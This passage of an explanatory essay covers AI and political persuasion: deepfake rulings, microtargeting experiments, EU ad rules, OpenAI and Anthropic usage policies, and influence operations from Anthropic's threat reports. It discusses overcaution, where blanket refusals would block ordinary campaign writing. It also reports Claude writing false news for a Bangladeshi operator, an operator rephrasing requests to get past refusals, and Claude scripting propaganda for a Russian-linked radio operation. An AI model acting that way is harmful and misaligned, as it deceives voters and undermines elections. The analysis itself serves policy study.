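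California's AB 2839 went further by prohibiting people from distributing digitally created or altered audio, images or video that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, if the material was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Judge John Mendez of the federal district court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

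The judge accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. The state had pointed to robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary that imitated Biden and told voters to stay at home. But the judge found the law one-sided, because it covered fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that made one look better. It also let almost anyone who received the material sue, even over a repost. Satirists could avoid liability only by adding a disclaimer, which the judge wrote "would kill the joke" and which in many cases would have filled the whole screen.

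The ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* suggests narrower laws that might survive a legal challenge. California could target false speech that actually interferes with voting, or false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also allow lawsuits only by candidates who were harmed. A model also has good reason to be strict about statements on voting procedure, because the electoral authority publishes the correct answer and an honest campaign gains nothing from getting it wrong.

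Judge Mendez had already struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to block deceptive election content. He ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. According to Legal Newsline, he did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment. In January 2026, California asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reinstate the law, and the appeal was still pending in July, National Law Review reported. The appeal may settle little for AI companies, because it is unclear how far Section 230 covers text that a company's own model generates.

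A federal judge has also struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law. Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* reports that the exceptions for fraud and defamation did not make the law constitutional, because it prohibited speech that merely risked harm. Arizona mostly requires labels instead. During the 90 days before an election, its law requires people who create deceptive deepfakes of candidates to disclose the use of AI, except in satire.

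Commercial advertisers have much less freedom. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their purchase, even if the seller believed it. Sellers need evidence for factual claims before they make them, and competitors can sue over false advertising. A company that says its pills cure arthritis needs studies to support the claim, while a candidate who says her opponent's plan will close hospitals does not. Advertisers can still make vague boasts such as "the best coffee in town."

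Courts have explained the difference partly by saying that sellers can easily check facts about their own products and are less likely to be frightened into silence because they want to make a profit. Governments also have more reason to abuse power over political claims, because officials would be judging their own critics. Other countries draw the line elsewhere. The United Kingdom, for example, makes it an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character in order to affect an election, unless the publisher had reasonable grounds to believe it.

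The First Amendment restricts governments, so an American AI company may refuse to write political lies that the law protects. But the worry about letting officials decide whether their critics are lying also applies to companies, which could favour their own interests or repeat the same mistake with millions of users.

### Can a model judge what is true?

The threat reports contain some encouraging evidence. Claude recognised that the claims in the Russian state media case were unverified, and when it researched the Malaysian platform's allegations against named people, it found nothing to corroborate them. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the challengers' expert argued that fact-checking was already working at scale through Community Notes, the corrections that X users write, and Grok, X's built-in AI model. The judge cited this evidence only to conclude that California hadn't ruled out less restrictive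 options, and he made no finding on how accurate either tool was.

Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Claude produced at least 300 false stories for the Bangladeshi operator. On the Malaysian platform, it refused some requests after identifying a document as political defamation, but the operator then negotiated milder wording to keep building the same capability. Recognising a falsehood is therefore not enough if the user can rephrase the request. A few notable cases also cannot show how often Claude judges correctly or how often it doubts true claims.

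Even a very capable model is likely to make some mistakes. It may have no information about an event that happened this morning, or about who owns a field outside a small town. Searching the web helps, but a model that counted matching reports could mistake the Moldovan loop, where several outlets carried one story, for independent confirmation. It would have to trace each report to its origin.

An unconfirmed claim may also be true. A nurse who reveals that her hospital hid an outbreak will be the only source until somebody investigates. A model that refused to write anything it could not verify would not help her, and would be most useful to people repeating what governments and large newspapers had already published.

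A model can enforce part of the rule without deciding what is true. It can refuse when the request itself reveals the deception, as when a user asks for invented events to publish as news, a forged memo, or the word "confirmed" on a claim nobody has confirmed. It can also check a polling date and refuse to write a wrong one. For most other claims, it can tell the user what it found and help with wording that matches the evidence. It might tell the council candidate that no public report mentions a closure, but that she could truthfully write "a nurse told me she fears the ward will close".

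## Stopping at messages aimed at particular voters

Suppose the council candidate truthfully writes, "A nurse told me she fears the ward will close," signs the message, and sends it only to people with a relative in that ward. Some voters would still object because she has picked the readers least able to take the news calmly. A rule against microtargeting could stop a message like this, even though it has a real author, a visible source and nothing false in it.

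### Three kinds of targeting

The simplest kind of targeting is choosing whom to contact. With four volunteers and one free weekend, the candidate can't visit every house, so she might visit only people who voted last time and tell them all the same thing.

She might also send different messages to different groups, such as a leaflet about buses to pensioners and one about nursery places to young parents.

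Finally, she could write a message from one person's data. She might give a model a resident's age, job and recent social media posts and ask for a letter that will win that resident over. Until recently, writing a different letter to each of 10,000 residents would have cost far too much for a council campaign, but a model makes it cheap.

### Private promises and private data

The main objection to tailored messages is that they let a politician avoid public scrutiny. A candidate could promise tenants that she will cap rents and promise landlords that she won't. If she said both at a public meeting, somebody would notice, but tenants rarely see what landlords receive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) argues more broadly in its preamble that targeting fragments public debate.

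Another objection is about privacy. A resident who gave her details to a shop or an app did not agree to let a political party work out her religion from them. Even if the party guesses correctly and sends her something useful, it has used information she never chose to share with it.

Tailoring can also exploit people's weaknesses. The EU preamble gives the example of showing an advertisement when and where people will be sensitive to it. Late at night, a man who has just lost his job might see an advertisement blaming immigrants, without knowing that the campaign chose him because he was out of work. This comes close to manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, because the influence is partly hidden and relies on a weakness in how he decides.

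These objections call for different remedies. Publishing every version of a message would expose the contradictory promises about rent, and asking for consent would deal with the misuse of data. Neither would do much for the man who lost his job, because he may have ticked a consent box months earlier and will not check a public archive at midnight.

Campaigners reply that politics has always been selective. Canvassers skip houses, and parties have long chosen which addresses get their letters. Candidates talk to farmers about milk prices and to teachers about class sizes, and few people consider this dishonest. Relevant messages also help voters. A wheelchair user who wants to know which party will put lifts in the station is more likely to find out if that party can send her the relevant page of its manifesto. The European Union accepts part of this argument, describing targeting in the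 same preamble as potentially useful for "reaching out to and informing citizens".

The comparison with older campaigning is a good defence of choosing whom to contact and a fairly good defence of writing for groups, but it weakens as the audience gets smaller. A reporter can attend the farmers' meeting, and a leaflet sent to a thousand pensioners will probably reach someone who shows it to a rival campaign. But a letter written for one person may have only one reader, and she can't tell if her neighbour's letter promises the opposite.

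### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

The case for refusing to tailor messages would be stronger if tailoring made them much more persuasive. Most experiments suggest that it adds little, though one found a large gain.

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested existing American policy advertisements on one set of people and used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom. In survey experiments, they compared this strategy with others, such as showing everyone the advertisement that had tested best overall. When all the advertisements were about the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the other strategies. That is a relative figure, so it could still mean a small change in opinion. The advantage appeared mainly for one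 of the two policies, and targeting by more than one personal characteristic did not detectably improve the results. A campaign might therefore get most of the benefit of targeting without a detailed file on each voter.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) tested messages tailored to individuals. Their experiment had 8,587 participants and covered four political issues. Participants described themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-4 used their answers to write a message for each person on the spot. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

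*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Riccardo Gallotti and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 live. Some of the opponents were given basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants moved towards its position were 81% higher than when they debated a person who did not have them. Without the facts, GPT-4 did about as well as people. Having the facts did not help human opponents.

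Hackenburg and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025). They studied conversations between nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Giving the model information about the participant increased its persuasive effect by less than half a percentage point on average, much less than training or instructing models to persuade did. Personal information made similarly little difference in the University of Zurich experiment on Reddit.

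These results conflict less than they seem to, and a modest benefit from personal data could fit both. The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people, whereas the *Science* study compared models with and without personal information. The debate study was also much smaller, and its estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%).

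A demographic profile may also add less in a conversation, because a model can respond to the person's own objections, which makes even an "untailored" conversation somewhat personal after the first reply. Tappin and colleagues matched people with advertisements by measuring how similar people had reacted to them. GPT-4 had to guess what would appeal to, say, a 30-year-old conservative nurse, and may sometimes have relied on a stereotype. That could explain why the older method seemed to achieve more with less data, but none of these experiments compares the two methods directly.

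The experiments used mostly ordinary facts about people, often ones that participants had provided themselves. None gave a model someone's debts or medical history with instructions to exploit them, so the results are weak evidence about the case of the man who has lost his job. Newer, more capable models may also use personal data better than those tested. But for ordinary campaign messages, the results suggest that a model that refused to tailor its writing would still provide most of the persuasive effect, so any case for refusing has to rest mainly on secrecy, privacy and exploitation.

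### The EU's conditions

The European Union allows targeted political advertising but attaches conditions. According to the European Commission, the EU's regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025 and requires political advertisements to carry labels showing who paid for them and how much they cost. The advertisements must also give information about any targeting.

The regulation's broad definition of political advertising covers most messages by or for parties and candidates, as well as messages designed to influence a vote or a law. A charity's paid campaign for a housing bill could therefore count. The definition excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity. The regulation does not restrict what advertisers may argue.

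The conditions on targeting apply only online. An advertiser who uses personal data to decide who sees a political advertisement must have collected the data directly from those people. Those people must also have given explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent. Even with consent, the advertiser may not profile people using sensitive data such as their ethnicity, religion, health or political opinions. This rule covers guesses too, so an advertiser who sorts people by presumed religion breaks it even if the guesses are wrong. Advertisers also may not target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age.

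A party can write to its members and newsletter subscribers without meeting these conditions, but only if it does not use personal data to choose who gets which message. Anyone who targets messages online must disclose which groups they aimed at, what kinds of data they used and whether an AI system was involved. Researchers, journalists and rival parties can ask for this information.

These conditions answer the objections to targeting fairly well. A rival who can find out that landlords and tenants received different advertisements can compare the promises, and the consent rules exclude data that voters gave to a shop. The conditions protect less consistently against exploitation, because the sensitive categories include health but not debt. An advertiser could still target people with money problems who had consented to the use of that information.

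The regulation also treats the three kinds of targeting alike, because its test is whether the advertiser used personal data. Using personal data to choose which voters see an advertisement counts as targeting, even if they all see the same one. A billboard outside a hospital does not count, although patients are its obvious audience.

An AI model would have difficulty applying this test. If a user asks for an advertisement aimed at women over 60 in Porto, the model can't tell whether those women have consented or whether the text will end up on a poster. It could remind the user of the conditions, which is more useful than refusing.

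### After Meta and Google withdrew

Meta and Google chose to stop carrying political advertising in the EU altogether. Pulse Z reports that Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and "legal uncertainty" arising from the limits on targeting and distribution. The two companies dominate online advertising in Europe (UTS, 2026), so campaigns lost their main places to buy untargeted as well as targeted advertisements.

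Political advertisements continued to appear on Facebook after Meta banned them. Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 was one of the first national votes after the ban. *The Houdini Ads*, a study by the Hungarian research organisation Political Capital, found that government-affiliated actors had paid for 87% of the 4.1 billion forints (about €10.6 million) spent on Google and Meta advertisements in Hungary in the first nine months of 2025. A working ban would have taken away a large advantage. But SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that 14 candidates from Fidesz, then the governing party, placed 181 political advertisements on Facebook in January 2026, and that Meta removed only 19, while the rest avoided explicit party branding.

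That is bad for voters, who could previously see a party's name on its advertisements. Companies adopted the ban in response to a transparency law, and it gave candidates a reason to hide the source of their advertisements.

Meta often acted too late to matter. EDMO's *The Houdini Ads* reports that a group called NEM ran 94 advertisements between October 2025 and mid-February 2026 to promote nine AI-generated videos. Meta eventually labelled 89 of them political, but by then NEM had spent at least 56 million forints (about €148,000) on them. The most popular video had 28 million views, while comparable videos without paid promotion had at most 57,000. Hungary has fewer than 10 million people, so many of those views must have been repeats. Fidesz lost the election despite the videos' reach.

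Tech Policy Press' *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* reports that researchers found a similar problem in Cyprus, where at least 2,457 advertisements passed Meta's checks around the 2026 parliamentary election. Candidates' official accounts had bought many of them, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations.

The ban also made political advertising harder to study. Researchers had relied on Meta's and Google's platforms to see who was buying advertisements and what they argued. One of them, Trisha Meyer, told EUobserver that she expected political advertising to become less visible rather than less common as it moved to parties' own accounts and to influencers. Arning writes in *To Ban or not to Ban* that roughly this happened in Hungary, where paid political content continued but became harder to find.

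Who Targets Me, which tracks political advertising, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* that the loss of online advertising probably helped the far-right AfD in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt, because mainstream parties had used it much more. It thinks the EU should have limited its law mainly to transparency and checks on who was advertising. AlgoSoc sets out a more favourable view, that a ban reduces the advantage of rich parties. It also notes that research finds relatively small effects from political advertising, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting or blaming the ban for an election result.

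The largest companies left before anyone could find out whether the EU's consent rules work, but their exit shows how a company may respond when a rule on targeting is difficult to apply. An AI company could do something similar by having its model refuse to write any political text whose readers it can't identify. The candidate with one leaflet for the whole town would then lose the model's help too.

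### OpenAI's rule on tailored persuasion

OpenAI has tried to avoid this by separating general persuasion from tailored persuasion. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, allows persuasive political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" but prohibits content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor businesses building on OpenAI's models can switch it off.

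In the document's examples, the model should write a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice. It should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, but can offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him. It should also refuse to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Great Britain by emphasising their money worries.

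OpenAI reviewed the Spec in 2025 after asking about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank possible answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed with the Spec about 80% of the time and that political content was one area of disagreement. LLMBase reports that OpenAI then clarified that content for a broad audience is allowed on any political topic, but declined to permit more tailored political content despite substantial support for it among participants. OpenAI explained that people judging one answer at a time may not consider the effects of tailoring persuasion on a large scale.

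A single letter to a single neighbour looks harmless, and contradictory promises become a worry only when there are many letters. The clarified political rule appears in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI updated the document again that December with principles for users under 18, and its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) mentions no change to the political rule.

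The rule is less clear than its examples make it look. Its main sentence is about manipulation, but in the example about young Britons, the model applies a different standard and declines to write anything "intended to influence" a demographic group's political views. A leaflet telling students how a party would change their loans is intended to influence them, but it doesn't manipulate anyone. It is also unclear what counts as a "broad audience". One prohibited request is for ways to turn "Indian voters" against the current administration. If that means voters in India, they are one of the largest electorates in the world, and every opposition party there is trying to do the same thing.

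In another example, a 41-year-old father of two who plans to vote for Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him information on topics that interest him and general arguments for the other candidate, but should not tailor its persuasion to him. He has plainly consented, and the EU's conditions mostly depend on consent. OpenAI doesn't rely on it because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The worry is reasonable, but under this rule a real voter who wants his opinions tested gets a weaker argument.

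OpenAI's rules for campaigns are stricter. Its help page on campaigning prohibits individualised or segmented messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one first. OpenAI also prohibits using its tools to assess which voter or audience should receive which message. Campaigns may still use the model to analyse data for their operations, so finding which districts had low turnout seems acceptable. Anthropic's usage policy also restricts voter targeting.

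A narrower rule would protect voters almost as well. A model could help a candidate write separately to pensioners and parents as long as she would be happy for each group to read the other's leaflet. It could refuse to guess from people's surnames which of them are Muslim, or to write a letter that uses a widow's loneliness to persuade her. It may even notice contradictory promises more easily than a journalist would, if a user asks for the tenants' letter and the landlords' letter in the same conversation. Careful users would avoid this by making the requests in separate conversations.

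A narrower rule would also let the candidate answer a resident who wrote to her about flooding in their street. The reply would use the resident's personal data and might well win their vote, but the resident supplied that information so that the candidate would respond to it.

### The Malaysian platform

The commercial platform aimed at Malaysia had millions of voter records and data on every parliamentary constituency for targeting, along with about a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic blocked the platform, and the fake accounts alone would have justified blocking it.

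If the operators had posted everything from a party's official accounts, using constituency data would have been ordinary campaigning. Malaysian voters elect one member of parliament in each constituency, so a candidate in a fishing district has good reason to talk about fishing. Constituency statistics also describe places, so a party can use them without knowing anything about a particular voter.

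The use of millions of voter records would still need a separate justification. Looking up who is registered to vote on a street is routine in many countries, but combining those records with other data to guess each person's religion or fears is much more intrusive. Before working on such a file, an AI assistant could ask where the data came from and what the campaign plans to infer from it. The answers might not justify the work, even if the party is honest and signs every message.

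Even if the platform had no voter data and its thousand accounts posted the same slogan to the whole country, readers would still mistake one operator for a thousand citizens. A model could refuse to help with those accounts under a rule against fake personas, without deciding whether targeting is acceptable.

The data could have made the deception worse, because an invented neighbour who knows the local complaints is more believable. But the platform's material does not seem to have spread, so the case is not evidence that targeting worked.

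## Stopping at volume and automation, or not limiting lawful persuasion

Suppose the council candidate tells the truth, signs every message and sends the same text to the whole town. None of the rules discussed so far would stop a model from helping her, but OpenAI's rules might if she wanted to produce or send those messages in bulk. Anthropic had a broader ban on political campaigning, which it dropped in 2025, and its rules on politics now mostly concern deception. The two companies disagree about whether volume alone can make honest persuasion harmful.

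### What OpenAI prohibits

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) effective from 20 November 2026 prohibits "political campaigning" and "lobbying" in the same line as election interference. Read alone, that line would rule out helping with a candidate's speech. On its help page, OpenAI defines campaigning more narrowly as generating or distributing campaign messaging at scale, even if the advocacy is only implied. The restriction applies to everyone, including a supporter acting alone.

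A campaign may use the model for event logistics, accessible formatting, cybersecurity and remarks that a person will deliver. It may not use the model to create campaign emails, texts, robocalls, posts, comments or replies, or to automate sending them. It also may not build a public chatbot that talks to voters, donors or journalists. Fake endorsements and testimonials are also prohibited, but a rule against invented people would cover even a single one.

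OpenAI does not say how many messages count as "scaled". It tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts such content or automates its distribution. A newsletter to forty party members could be the "everyday writing" that OpenAI permits or one of the campaign emails that it prohibits. Audience size alone does not decide what is allowed. The model can draft a speech that millions will watch on television, because a person delivers it, but it may not write a stream of text messages for far fewer supporters.

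The definition covers only candidates, parties and ballot measures. A charity that mass-produces messages in favour of a clean-air law isn't campaigning in this sense. It may be lobbying, which the help page mentions but does not define.

OpenAI says its limits are meant to give "the public, civil society, and governments more time to adapt to AI". That is a reason for a temporary rule, but OpenAI does not say what would show that society had adapted. OpenAI was already concerned about bulk writing almost two years before it released ChatGPT. Its policy changelog shows that it clarified a ban on tweet and Instagram generators in February 2021.

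The limits on use became more important in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI stopped testing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and said it would deal with that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring their use. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called this a mistake given the models' growing persuasive power. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical or biological attack.

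OpenAI repeated the ban on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, and continued to refuse political advertisements on its platform.

### How Anthropic's ban ended

An early version of Anthropic's policy prohibited businesses from using its models for "political campaigning or lobbying", including political advocacy. In June 2024, Anthropic merged its rules for businesses with those for everyone else. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) presented the new wording on politics as a clarification, saying that the company had "consistently prohibited" lobbying and campaigning.

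The clarified ban in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited users from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", and from trying to influence officials' decisions on legislation or policy. Read literally, it would have stopped Claude from helping a resident ask her councillor for a pedestrian crossing, or from helping with McIntyre's leaflet. The ban applied at any volume, even to a single letter.

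Anthropic abandoned this approach in a policy that took effect on 15 September 2025. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had found the ban an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. The company still considered AI's influence on democratic processes a prominent risk, but it had decided that a blanket ban hindered legitimate users too much. The new restrictions covered uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved "voter and campaign targeting".

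Anthropic has since revised its *Usage Policy* again. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, dates the new version to 12 November 2026. It adds a section on deceptive campaigns, which prohibits fake personas and news outlets, and intentionally hiding who sponsors a message meant to influence the public or officials. Users may not set up networks of supposedly independent websites to get search engines and AI systems to repeat the sites' claims. The section also prohibits building or selling tools for such campaigns, which would cover the Malaysian platform.

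The 2024 policy prohibited a trade association's signed lobbying letter to a minister, while the current one allows it unless the association sends it through a front group. The current policy also no longer names voter targeting, which the 2025 announcement singled out, although the rules on privacy and profiling still restrict some of it.

Anthropic also treats unnecessary refusals as failures. In its 2026 election tests, it paired 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, including requests to create campaign content.

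| Request from an openly identified campaign | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A speech for the candidate to deliver | Allowed | Not prohibited |
| Signed, truthful emails in bulk | Prohibited | Not prohibited, unless automated messages hide their artificial origin |
| A public chatbot that argues for the candidate | Prohibited | Not prohibited, but it must disclose that it is an AI |
| Deciding which voters should get which message | Prohibited | Not named, though privacy rules apply |
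| Comments from invented supporters | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers, and OpenAI may approve national security and intelligence uses. Neither policy specifies whether these exceptions could cover a government's covert messaging abroad, such as the American campaign in the Philippines against China's vaccine.

Other developers are mostly closer to Anthropic. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, barred deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes but did not ban campaigning in general. xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy relied mainly on general duties to obey the law and avoid harm. Meta and Mistral have released models that anyone can download, so they cannot see what a campaign writes with a copy on its own computer, whatever their terms prohibit.

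Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) compared the three companies' public plans for the elections and found no plan on generative AI from any other major platform. The plans came out before the vote, so they cannot show how campaigns used AI or whether the safeguards worked.

### When propaganda needed a staff

The best argument for OpenAI's caution is that mass propaganda used to need many workers. A government that wanted to flood a country with messages had to find writers, translators and printers, some of whom might refuse the work or expose it. Lyudmila Savchuk, for example, took a job at the Internet Research Agency in early 2015 and then told journalists what went on there.

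The need for workers also limited honest campaigns. An unpopular candidate would have trouble finding volunteers to write letters and knock on doors, so the amount of campaigning gave voters a rough idea of her support. With a model, one supporter can write as much as a thousand volunteers.

Anthropic's cases show that operators can now automate much of the work. The Bangladeshi operator used one program to request fake news from Claude and another to schedule the finished videos on YouTube, so the system needed little supervision. The Iranian institutions had Claude produce planning documents that, in Anthropic's view, would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. As a result, fewer people were in a position to object or tell a journalist.

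But long before AI, campaigns could reach millions of people without many willing workers. A small crew can make a television advertisement, and a direct-mail company will print a million letters for anyone who pays. Workers are not a very reliable safeguard either. The Internet Research Agency kept operating for years after Savchuk spoke out. The Chinese operation with hundreds of staff came to light because one user described it to ChatGPT, which suggests that an AI company can sometimes be better placed than an employee to expose an operation.

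A model can also refuse, as Claude did when the operator in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants. Neither protection is reliable if operators use an openly released model, which they may be able to train not to refuse.

The argument is also weaker for honest campaigns than for deceptive ones. Very few printers would have refused to print a truthful leaflet about bus services, so replacing them removes no real check on what the leaflet says. Voters do lose some information about how many people support the candidate. That loss matters, but it does much less harm than letting one person secretly impersonate a crowd.

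### Leaving lawful persuasion to the law

The free-expression case begins with the fact that repeating an honest message doesn't make it dishonest. A party that mails a million signed, truthful letters deceives nobody, and people who don't want them can throw them away. If the letters cause a problem, legislators can limit campaign spending or restrict unsolicited messages, as many countries already do.

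The US Supreme Court's reasoning in Citizens United supports the case against volume limits. The Court upheld disclosure rules partly because they put no ceiling on campaigning, which a volume limit would do. Its rulings restrict governments, so OpenAI can still set such a limit. But voters can remove legislators who write a bad election law and courts can strike it down, while a campaign that dislikes OpenAI's rule can only complain or go to another company.

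Small campaigns may have the most to lose. A national party has a press office and can pay an agency, while a council candidate writes her own material after work. If 300 residents email her about flooding in the same week, a model could help her answer them all before the election. OpenAI's list of prohibited uses includes campaign "messaging responses", so she could not safely assume that the company's permission for everyday writing covered her replies.

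Unlimited AI wouldn't necessarily make elections more equal. The national party can use the same model, and it has a longer mailing list and more money for advertising. AI helps much more with writing messages than with getting people to read them, so it could help the candidate answer her mail without helping her catch up with a rival who can afford to reach every home.

The best reply to the free-expression case is that people have limited attention. Suppose 5,000 residents each press a button, and a model writes a different letter for each of them to send to their councillor about a pedestrian crossing. Every letter has a real signatory who agrees with it. The councillor still can't read them all, and she can't tell which residents care deeply about the crossing and which spent two seconds on it.

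However, campaigns have used form letters for decades, and officials have learned to give them less weight than letters people clearly wrote themselves. They may learn to treat AI-written letters the same way. This somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that people need time to adapt, but it is also a reason to expect that they will.

### How persuasive are the models?

A limit on volume would be easier to justify if each message had a large effect. The *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found little benefit from personal data, also tested what makes a model persuasive. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again.

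Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most successful approach was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An honest candidate who used a highly persuasive model might therefore make many false claims without knowing it.

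Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek, Benjamin Lewis and colleagues had participants talk with a model that argued for one of the leading candidates before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). In the American experiment, with 2,306 participants, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, at around 10 points among opposition voters.

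These figures measure changes in how strongly people support a candidate, not the percentage of people who changed their vote. Someone whose support for Trump drops from 90 to 86 will still almost certainly vote for him. The shifts matter most for people who are close to undecided.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is especially important because it suggests that AI can affect what people do, while the other experiments mostly measured survey answers.

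These experiments measured what happened when someone paid attention to a model, usually in one conversation. None tested what happens when a voter receives fifty messages instead of five, or when both parties use equally good models.

*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, examined DCWeekly, a website with links to Russian propaganda that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles. The researchers compared its articles from before and after the change, and asked Americans to read some of them in a survey experiment. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI, and the articles remained about as persuasive as before.

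DCWeekly could therefore produce more propaganda without making it noticeably worse. But the experiment gave people articles to read, so it didn't measure how many would have found them on their own. Publishing more articles may not bring the site more readers.

### Laboratory conversations and unread posts

In the experiments, models changed people's opinions, sometimes by a lot, but the threat reports describe operators who published thousands of posts that hardly anyone noticed. This is probably mainly because researchers recruited people to read an argument or spend several minutes in a conversation, whereas someone scrolling through comments can ignore them.

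Suppose a party's chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by four points, but only one voter in 200 uses it. The average movement across the electorate is then 0.02 points. Many of the people who choose to talk to it will also already support the party.

Anthropic found that most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement. This counts against claims that content that is easy to produce automatically brings mass influence. But Anthropic disrupted several operations before they could build an audience, so some might have drawn more engagement if they had continued.

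A bigger problem with using these cases to judge OpenAI's rule is that covert operators often start with fake accounts that nobody follows, while an established party has members, mailing lists and an advertising budget. The failure of the Kenyan tweets, for example, is very weak evidence of what would happen if a governing party sent ten times as many signed emails.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed field experiments on American campaigns in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. The effects were larger in some other settings, such as primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party loyalty. The experiments predate campaigns' use of AI models, which may persuade better than a leaflet or a volunteer.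 Still, the findings are a good reason to doubt that more of the same kind of message would be dangerous.

### A radio station in Bangui

Anthropic rated eight of its nine influence cases on the Breakout Scale, which tracks how far material spreads.

| Operation | Rating | Anthropic's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-linked operation in the Central African Republic | Four | Daily radio broadcasts, with further distribution by Telegram channels and local news outlets |
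| Three Iranian institutions | Three | Sympathetic channels shared the material on several platforms |
| Invented news in Bangladesh | Three | Matching videos appeared on several platforms |
| Emirati-linked campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Three | Activity on several platforms, but no confirmed policy effect |
| LKM Company | Two | No spread beyond its own websites and accounts |
| Platform aimed at Malaysia | Two | Several platforms, but no spread into real communities |
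| MEK-aligned operation | Two | Distribution through its own media and amplifying accounts |
| Kenyan tweets | One | Confined to one platform |
| Russian state-media work | Not rated | None given |

The highest rating went to an operation that supplied Radio Lengo Songo, a station broadcasting on 98.9 FM, although other operations had more articles or more fake accounts. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to an investigation by All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that Anthropic cites. The station existed years before Claude and could reach people without social media, which is valuable in a country where most people are not online.

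The operator, a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, chose the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. Much of the material praised the government and Wagner and attacked France and the domestic opposition. The operator told Claude to avoid formatting habits that would make the text look AI-generated. Most of the text read as if a local journalist had written it.

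Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a former Wagner influence organisation. According to the assessment Anthropic cites, Russia's foreign intelligence service took over Politology in late 2023. The operation coordinated with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS. It also arranged for material to reach the national broadcaster by exchanging airtime for places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists. Some texts were for the president's spokesperson and the director of the Russian House, a cultural centre in Bangui.

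Under Nimmo's scale, an operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media carry its message. The station's own broadcasts are a slightly odd example, because an operation that supplies its own station hasn't persuaded an independent editor to repeat anything. The local outlets that carried the material are better evidence of breakout. Anthropic does not report how many people listened or whether they believed what they heard.

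Claude seems to have made the operation cheaper to run. The operator even used it for personnel work, including job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process and recommendations on which staff to keep. But Claude did not provide the audience, and the operation still needed staff, a transmitter and political connections.

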